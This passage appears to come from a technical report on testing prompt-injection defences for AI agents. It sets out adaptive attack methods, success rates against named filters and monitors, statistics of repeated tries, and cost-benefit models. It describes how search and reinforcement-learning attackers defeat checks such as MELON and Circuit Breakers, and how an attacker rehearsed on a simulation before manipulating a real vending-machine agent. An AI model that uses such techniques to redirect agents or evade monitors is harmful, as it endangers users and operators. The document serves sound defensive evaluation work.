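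The attacks came from four families, which all repeat a cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and revising the best ones. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. In the search method, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family was attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with 20,000 dollars in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

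The attack success rates first reported for most of the defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks raised most of those rates above 90 percent. For two of the prompt-based defences, success rose from as little as 1 percent with static attacks to over 95 percent with the search method. Reinforcement learning reached 98 percent against the third and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. One of the hidden checks, Data Sentinel, failed in every case.

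The next table gives results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the AgentDojo benchmark, in which an assistant uses tools such as email while reading text that an attacker may have altered. Success rates are shares of scenarios. The last column gives the median number of queries before the search first succeeded, leaving out scenarios where it never did.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries |
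|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A defender who looked only at static attacks would rate both MELON and PIGuard as perfect. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the static attack would not have helped the defender compare defences, because it never succeeded, whether the model had one of these defences or none. The search attack succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent of scenarios.

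Some of the comparisons isolate the effect of adaptation. MetaSecAlign is a version of the Llama 3.3 model trained to ignore planted instructions. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against it, and the search method raised this to 96 percent. The same search had a success rate of 100 percent against the original Llama model, so the training gave very little protection against an attacker who could keep revising the attack. The training did raise the median number of queries the attacker needed from 14 to 37.

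Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains from feedback and how much from knowing the design. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant tries to take the same actions. On Llama 3.3, the static attack succeeded in 23 percent of scenarios. A search that received feedback but no description of MELON succeeded in 76 percent, and a search with full knowledge of the design succeeded in 95 percent. Secrecy therefore helped this defender, but the attacker gained more from repeated attempts with feedback (53 percentage points) than from knowing the design (a further 19).

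These rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmark its designer had chosen where they could. The AgentDojo tests also used only 80 scenarios.

### Running a sound test

A test should begin with a written threat model. Without one, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and two tests of the same defence can give different results with no way to tell which applies. The test of *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, has a clear threat model, in which the attacker receives a description of the defence, can see which actions it blocked but not the model's internal states, and gets 200 tries per case.

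Small differences in what the attacker can see may change a test's result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 copies of a language model that share notes and have 320 tries between them. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make an assistant take a specified action unrelated to the user's task. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and Gemini 4 Argon as the target, no attack succeeded within 150 tries. When the attacker could also read the target's private reasoning, attacks succeeded in 8 scenarios.

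The testers should know how the defence works. Otherwise, the defender may mistake their ignorance for the strength of the defence, and attack success will jump once someone reads the description, as it did for MELON, from 76 to 95 percent. Participants in the 2025 contest did not know that some of the systems had extra defences, so even their results may understate what informed people can do. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details.

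Testers also need freedom to tailor their attacks and retune their programs. An attack program can fail because its settings are wrong or because its scores don't show it how to improve, and a tester may then mistake a faulty attack for a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, tested it with an existing attack program, but the program's score stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence. Because those scores gave the program no way to improve its attacks, the paper did not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness and limited its claims to static attacks.

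Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does worse than a static one. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an assistant tries to take against a set of rules. Static attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and a hand-made adaptive attack 2.6 percent. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the static attacks, so the lower figure is more a measure of this attack than of Progent. The test was small, so the difference may also be due to chance.

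The measured success rate also depends on which attack program the tester uses. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked a small open-weight model with two methods. The gradient-based method succeeded 24.1 percent of the time, and the method in which a language model rewrites the attack succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. They also found that some language models refuse to write attacks because of their safety training. A careless tester could record such a refusal as a success for the defence.

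Attacking programs may also improve if they can carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon to attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of strategies. The target resisted in 35 percent of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5 percent when the attacker could add to it after each success.

### Budgets and units

Any test report should state how many attempts the testers were allowed, because attack success usually rises with the number of attempts. If success is still rising when the test stops, the final figure depends on that limit as much as on the defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attack program in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

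The same model looks much safer in another test. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes helped organise it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

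Success rates per attempt are also a poor way to compare a defended system with an undefended one in a contest, because participants choose where to spend their effort. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without Spotlighting and 43.7 percent with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but it is at least as likely that different people attacked the two systems, or that someone found an attack that worked and kept submitting shorter versions of it because the contest rewarded short attacks.

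### Checking successes and counting lost use

Someone should read the successful attacks, because an attack program learns to score highly by whatever means the scoring allows. When Nasr and colleagues tested one of the training-based defences, their program scored well by repeating the target phrase many times, since language models tend to copy repeated text. A high score obtained this way is little evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on weaknesses in the scoring. Automatic scoring can also miss real successes, so human judges ruled on appeals in the contest.

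The usual symptom of a scoring problem is that two judges disagree, as they did about how often attacks on the MAGIC defender succeeded.

Finally, a test has to measure how much legitimate use the defence blocks or spoils. A defence can stop every attack by making the system useless, and the attack success rate alone won't show this. In the AgentDojo results, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the assistant completed 39 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defence.

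*MINE* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a test where a model answers questions about documents that contain planted instructions. Two rival defences kept attack success low by discarding the document, and their accuracy on one dataset fell to 6.2 and 9.8 percent. The comparison comes from the designers of a competing defence, who had an interest in the result, but anyone can detect this kind of failure by measuring accuracy.

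### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search method on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The best human attempts needed as few as 50 queries.

The comparison favours people in one respect: it counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run without restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A defender who hires one or two testers should therefore not expect them to match the whole group's 100 percent success rate.

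By mid-2026 the best attack programs had improved a great deal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning against many versions of its own models. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5.1 as the target, the attacker succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios taken from the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13 percent for humans.

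The 13 percent can't be a collective figure like the one for the 29 scenarios, because the contest's participants together broke even the most resistant model in 35 percent of scenarios. GPT-Red could also query the target repeatedly while it revised each attack. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did only about as well as the human attacks when it had to write an attack without such queries. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

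The main reason to test a defence with both automated attacks and human attackers is that one may find failures the other misses. A program can try thousands of variations on the attacks its rules allow, while a person may notice that the rules leave something out.

Replaying old human attacks is a poor substitute for testing with people. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the contest against the newer GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. Kurakin and colleagues report similar results for recent Gemini models, with success rates below 1 percent. These evaluations are static, even though the attacks were adaptive when people first wrote them.

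If a defender does reuse old attacks, it matters which model they originally broke. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken, so a single replay can miss a real weakness.

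### Do large budgets exaggerate the risk?

A defender may object that real attackers don't have 800 queries, a description of the defence and a cluster of processors. The phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe suggest that some attackers put in far less effort. Dziemian and colleagues also note that their participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers would have to find this out. The researchers call the measured success rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks occur.

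Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the defence rather than the attacker's limits. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but Nasr and colleagues don't think this is true of a defence that can be broken in a day on a group of ordinary graphics processors.

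For every combination of model and defence tested with the search method, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110. An attacker could make that many queries by hand in a few days.

The defender might notice so many failed attempts, but an attacker can often practise elsewhere. In one experiment by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red attacked an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took orders by chat. GPT-Red received a description of the system and prepared its attacks on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

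The objection is still right about risk. A defence that raises the median number of queries from 13 to 46, as PIGuard did on Gemini 2.5 Pro, may deter an attacker who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but probably not one who hopes to redirect a bank transfer. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Large budgets are suitable for testing a claim that a defence is robust, but estimating the expected loss also requires knowing the attackers' costs and how many attackers there are.

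### Later tests and defences that held up better

Other researchers have also found that adaptation raises attack success, though often by less. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50 percent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the static attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher.

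Hofer and colleagues found GPT-5 much harder to attack than small open-weight models, with only about 5 percent of attacks succeeding. Attacks prepared on the small models did not carry over to it. This limits how far the 2025 results apply, since an attacker who can't query a leading model may gain little from practising on a small open-weight one. GPT-5's resistance also fits the earlier results for GPT-5 Mini, which resisted the search method better than the other models in most of the comparisons by Nasr and colleagues.

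Some newer models have done better after training against strong attack programs. GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts then succeeded against it in the contest scenarios. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues kept some kinds of task and the strongest attacks out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in that test. The result is encouraging, but the same company built the attacker and the defender. In the MAGIC experiments, the defender also resisted the attacker it had trained against well, but other attack programs still got through.

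*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. Its designers tested it with a program that rewrote each attack up to six times against the live defence. Attacks succeeded about a quarter as often as they did without the defence. The defence was much weaker against attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of a message, instead of adding a new action. These attacks succeeded in 13 of 18 cases.

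Defences outside the model have worked well so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 20,000 adaptive attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets, tested against nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

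Progent also works outside the model. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, it cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. Such defences probably do better because planted text can change what a model tries to do, but can't change a fixed rule about what the program permits. The attacker then has to find something harmful that the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues call their evidence one small data point, because they used a weak model and a single type of adaptive attack, and they leave stronger attacks on Progent to later work.

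CaMeL, another system that uses rules of this kind, completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended assistant, and used nearly three times as much text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of these systems control actions well but are weaker at preventing indirect leaks of private information.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their tests. These defences fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so in most of the chosen scenarios an attack could not have succeeded. Including them would have produced excellent scores that were little guide to their performance on harder cases. A fair test would use tasks in which the assistant must read something before deciding what to do, such as following the instructions in a colleague's email, and a fixed plan is least useful for these tasks.

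### What success and failure show

One verified successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim that a defence stops all such attacks. It doesn't show that the defence is useless, because a defence that sometimes fails may still prevent enough harm to be worth using.

A failed attempt to break a defence shows less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much a failed attempt shows depends on who tried, what they knew and how long they had.

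In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker Gemini models each attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with 150 tries per scenario, and none succeeded. By the usual statistical calculation, 0 successes in 100 scenarios is good evidence that an attacker would succeed in fewer than about 3 percent of similar ones, but this applies only to the attacker tested. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 percent with the full budget of 320 tries.

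More scenarios or more tries with the weaker attackers would have narrowed the margin of error without revealing this. The 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter call for the same caution, because they all came from one attack program. These tests of Gemini don't measure the risk to Google's users, because they left out the protections Google normally runs around the model and used requests for harmless actions, which a model may have less reason to refuse.

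Kurakin and colleagues found that attack success tended to rise with the general ability of the attacking model. An unchanged defence can therefore pass a careful test one year and fail the same test the next, because the testers have a better attacking model. Repeating the old test exactly is also difficult, since most researchers don't release their attack programs for fear of misuse.

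## Estimating expected loss from test results

In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, the security company Snyk calls its attack success rates an "empirical stand-in for likelihood", but such a rate leaves out how many attackers there are and how often each one tries. To turn it into a loss, the defender needs three quantities besides the H, B and C of the payoff table:

- N, the number of attackers who take part in a given period;
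- t, the number of tries each of them makes;
- r, the chance that one try succeeds.

If every success does separate harm, as with spam, the expected loss for the period is

N × t × r × H + B + C.

If an attacker does all the harm with the first success, as when stealing a password file, the expected loss is

N × [1 − (1 − r)^t] × H + B + C.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of t independent tries succeeds, because (1 − r)^t is the chance that they all fail.

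Suppose 20 attackers make 50 tries each, a try succeeds 1 percent of the time, and a success costs the defender 10,000 dollars. Ignoring B and C, the first formula gives a loss of 100,000 dollars and the second about 79,000. If each attacker makes 500 tries, the first gives 1 million and the second about 199,000, because the second counts only each attacker's first success as harmful.

Some attackers need an attack that works every time, perhaps because they want to sell it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if all of a given number of tries succeed. An attack that works 90 percent of the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 35 percent of the time.

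The loss from blocked use, B, can outweigh a gain in safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of coding assistants with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. Opus 5 refused 89.0 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 percent and helped with 91.6 percent. If 1 percent of requests are malicious, Sonnet's extra refusals are worthwhile only if answering a malicious request does at least about 240 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. This ratio is too high for most operators, because few ordinary requests look as suspicious as the legitimate ones in the test.

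Published results also use different measures. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, while Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5 percent for a browser agent. As VentureBeat points out, the first figure measures resistance to known attacks and the second measures how often an adaptive attacker succeeded, so subtracting the first from 1 doesn't make them comparable.

### What a clean test rules out

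An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can be likely to succeed at least once over many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success is 60 percent in 90 tries and 98 percent in 400. In 500 tries, it is about 99 percent, or 39 percent if the chance per try is 0.1 percent.

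Suppose a tester makes 300 independent tries and none succeeds. If each try had a 1 percent chance of success, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of success. When n tries all fail and n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The same 300 failed tries are therefore compatible with a system that an attacker with 500 tries would almost certainly break. To be confident that such an attacker has at most a 5 percent chance of success, the defender would need an upper bound of about 0.01 percent per try, which takes about 29,000 tries without a success. In general, for this level of assurance, the test needs nearly 60 times as many tries as the attack.

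The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed is 2.3 percent. More attempts in the same 129 scenarios would improve the estimate for those scenarios but provide hardly any information about the ones left out.

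The bound also holds only for attacks that come from the same source as the test attacks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI's attack program succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05 percent of direct prompt injection attempts. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have a 22 percent chance of producing at least one success. In the indirect injection benchmark that Anthropic used, single attempts against the same model succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, about 60 times the 0.05 percent rate. The two tests cover different kinds of injection, and OpenAI had trained the model on attacks from its own program, so neither rate is a safe substitute for the other.

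Gemini 4 Argon shows a similar gap. In a Gray Swan test covered by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, a copy of the model had more tries and compromised it far more often.

### Comparing the formula with published rates

Several developers now report attack success rates for more than one number of tries, so we can check the assumption that tries are independent. In the next table, the agent benchmark is a set of 1,130 injection attacks that had worked across many models, and the coding test gives an attack program 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios. Both come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6,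 which was operating a computer through its screen.

| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, agent benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agent benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agent benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
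| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row. Rounding could explain most of the difference for Opus 5 on the agent benchmark, but not for the rows with 100 or 200 tries.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose there are ten targets and the average chance of success per try is 1 percent. If every target has a 1 percent chance, about 63 percent of them are broken within 100 tries each. If one target has a 10 percent chance and the other nine can't be broken, no more than 10 percent are ever broken. The coding test fits this pattern. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 13 scenarios, while the other 27 scenarios were not broken in 200 tries each.

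This error always makes the formula underestimate how many targets survive, as long as tries on the same target are independent. The function (1 − r)^t curves upwards in r, so its average over unequal targets is at least as large as its value at the average r.

The independence formula can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures. Kurakin and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon, attacking itself, succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 tries and 34 percent within 320. Extending the first figure by the formula gives only 26 percent at 320 tries, and the estimate would be lower still if some targets were harder than others. With 100 scenarios, chance could account for part of the gap, but the attackers were sharing notes, so learning is a natural explanation.

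A study by Cisco is harder to interpret. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports attack success rates for single prompts and for conversations, which averaged about five prompts each. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7 to 24.7 percent, while five independent tries at 2.7 percent would give about 13 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6 to 16.2 percent, close to what five independent tries would give. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9 to 30.9 percent. Extra tries can't make an attacker less successful, so the two tests must have used attacks of different quality. That difference may also explain part of the rise for GPT-5.4.

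Scoring errors also accumulate over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if a judge wrongly records a success with probability f on each try, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 tries, about 63 percent of unbreakable targets would appear broken.

### Predicting success at larger numbers of tries

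A better formula has to allow for targets of unequal difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance per try varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When the number of tries n is large, the share of requests that survive is then approximately

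[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The useful part is the power of n. Every tenfold increase in tries divides the surviving share by the same number, 10^α. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so the survivors disappear slowly.

To make a forecast, the tester gives each request the same number of tries, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. If S(n) is the share of requests that survived the test, the forecast for a larger number of tries m is

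S(m) = S(n) × (n/m)^α.

Suppose a defence still blocks 40 percent of requests after 100 tries at each, and α is 0.4. The forecast share still blocked after 1,000 tries is 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16 percent, so attacks would have succeeded on about 84 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack programs, two models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that applies the independence formula to each request separately. The simpler method fails because, when all 100 tries at a request fail, it estimates the chance of success as exactly zero and so predicts that no number of further tries will succeed. In one case, the true success rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6 percent. The simpler method predicted 77.2 percent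 and the new one 89.4.

Which of two attack programs succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program that makes random changes to spelling and capital letters succeeded less often than a trained attacker with one try but more often with 15. A defender who ranks threats by single-try success rates could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

The published figures for Opus 4.5 allow a similar rough forecast. The surviving share fell from 66.4 percent at 10 tries to 37.0 percent at 100, a factor of about 1.8. If it fell by the same factor again, it would be about 21 percent at 1,000 tries. This forecast is only a guess at the scale of the risk, because it uses two data points and the share fell more slowly between 1 try and 10.

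The fitted values describe one set of requests, one attacker, one model and one judge, and Feng and colleagues warn that changing the requests may change all the forecasts. The forecasts also depend on the assumption that tries on the same request are independent, which rules out an attacker who learns. A beta distribution gives every request a nonzero chance of success, so the formula implies that attacks on every target eventually succeed. If a rule in ordinary program code makes some attacks impossible, the forecast will be too high for very large numbers of tries. If no try succeeds, the counts contain no information about how difficulty varies, so the distribution cannot be fitted.

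### Forecasting failures that never occurred in the test

To forecast failures from a test that produced none, the tester needs a finer measurement than success or failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the probability that a model gives a harmful output to a particular query. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so the tester can calculate the probability of a specific output even when it is far too unlikely to appear in practice.

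They then look only at the most dangerous queries in the test. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

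where p is the probability of the harmful output. The logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is then close to a straight line for high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−8 probability of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have recorded no failures, even though the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that causes a failure one time in ten.

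Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that tends to be too high is safer for a defender deciding whether to release a system.

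The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Because the line depends on ten queries, a single unusual one can change it a great deal.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which underestimates the chance of harmful advice worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful advice. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

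The more serious limit for security is that the simulated attackers did not adapt. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues leave changes in that source to future work. Their method can estimate how often a large number of similar users will cause a failure, but not what happens when someone studies the model and searches for a query unlike any in the sample. They also did not check forecasts for more than 1,000 times the size of the test, although a popular service may receive billions of queries.

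### Which attackers take part

The number of attackers, N, also depends on the defence. As in the payoff table, a try is worthwhile for the attacker only if the expected gain, rG, is greater than the cost, K. If tries are independent, earlier failures don't change this condition, so an attacker who knows r will never start if the first try isn't worthwhile. But an attacker who learns may accept losses at first to improve later tries, and one who doesn't know r may try a few times to find out.

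Some tests estimate what a successful attack costs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who values a jailbreak at $100 would therefore attack Grok 4.5 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro.

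The search found no successful attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost of finding one above 14,200 dollars. The test doesn't support a bound that high. After 1,500 failures, the upper bound on the success rate at 95 percent confidence is 0.2 percent, or one attack in 500. If 14,200 dollars paid for 1,500 equally expensive attacks, 500 would cost about 4,700 dollars, which is the lower bound on the average cost of a success at the same confidence level. That is still 17 times the cost on Gemini.

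FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. A company that counts only its own losses can treat the attacker's departure as a complete success, but the attacker's victims may be no better off.

### Defences that only raise the cost

A defence can reduce expected loss even if every remaining attacker eventually gets through. Suppose a system has 100 casual attackers, who each gain 50 dollars and do 200 dollars of harm if they succeed, and two determined ones, who each gain 20,000 dollars and do 50,000 dollars of harm. Every try costs 1 dollar. Without a defence, a try succeeds 10 percent of the time, so a casual attacker earns an average of 4 dollars per try after costs, and everyone attacks. If they all continue until they succeed, the total loss is 120,000 dollars.

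If a defence cuts the success rate to 1 percent, casual attackers lose an average of 50 cents per try, so they leave. Determined attackers still expect to gain 199 dollars per try, so they continue until they succeed, which costs the defender 100,000 dollars. If the defence costs 8,000 dollars in running expenses and blocked use, the defender's total loss is 108,000 dollars, which is 12,000 less than without the defence. A test that allowed unlimited tries would have recorded a 100 percent success rate with or without the defence.

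If the defender can also detect and exclude an attacker after 100 tries, each determined attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding, and the total falls to about 71,000 dollars. Without the defence, the same limit would make little difference, because an attacker with a 10 percent chance of success on each try will almost always succeed within 100 tries.

How valuable a defence appears depends on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on coding tasks with an added safeguard that inspects text before the model acts on it. With extended reasoning on, the safeguard reduced the share of attempts that succeeded by 70 percent, from 7.03 to 2.09 percent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only about a third, from 23 to 15 of 40. A defender who loses money with every success should use the per-attempt figure, and one who loses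 everything with the first success should use the per-scenario figure.

Even the second figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary attackers, who usually know less about the system and can make fewer attempts than the attacker in Anthropic's test. The defender should use lower values of t and r for these attackers.

### Very large harms

Most of a system's expected loss can come from an event that has never happened. Suppose a system suffers 1,000 small successful attacks a year, each costing 100 dollars, and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a large attack costing 1 billion dollars. The small attacks contribute 100,000 dollars to the expected annual loss, and the large one contributes 1 million. Ten years of records have a 99 percent chance of containing only small attacks, and a defender who averaged those records would estimate about one eleventh of the true expected loss.

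The largest term in the expected loss is also the least certain. The large attack contributes 100,000 dollars if its chance is 0.01 percent and 10 million if its chance is 1 percent. A forecast within a factor of ten, which Jones and colleagues achieved about 72 percent of the time, would still allow any value in this range.

The defender may not need a precise figure to make a decision. A safeguard that costs 50,000 dollars a year and halves the chance of the large attack is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.01 percent. The defender then needs only enough evidence to show whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If the evidence can't show this, the choice depends on how cautious the defender wants to be, as it does when planning for a range of attack frequencies.

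The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A company worth 50 million dollars can't lose more than that, so the large attack adds at most 50,000 dollars a year to its own expected loss. The safeguard costs 50,000 dollars and would save the company at most 25,000, but it would save 500,000 across everyone affected.

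## Deciding how much to spend on finding and repairing failures

A safeguard with a fixed price is either worth buying or not, but a defender can spend any amount on testing and repair. The standard rule comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds with no further spending, S(z) that chance after spending z, and H the loss from a breach times the probability of an attack. The net benefit of spending z is

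[p − S(z)] × H − z.

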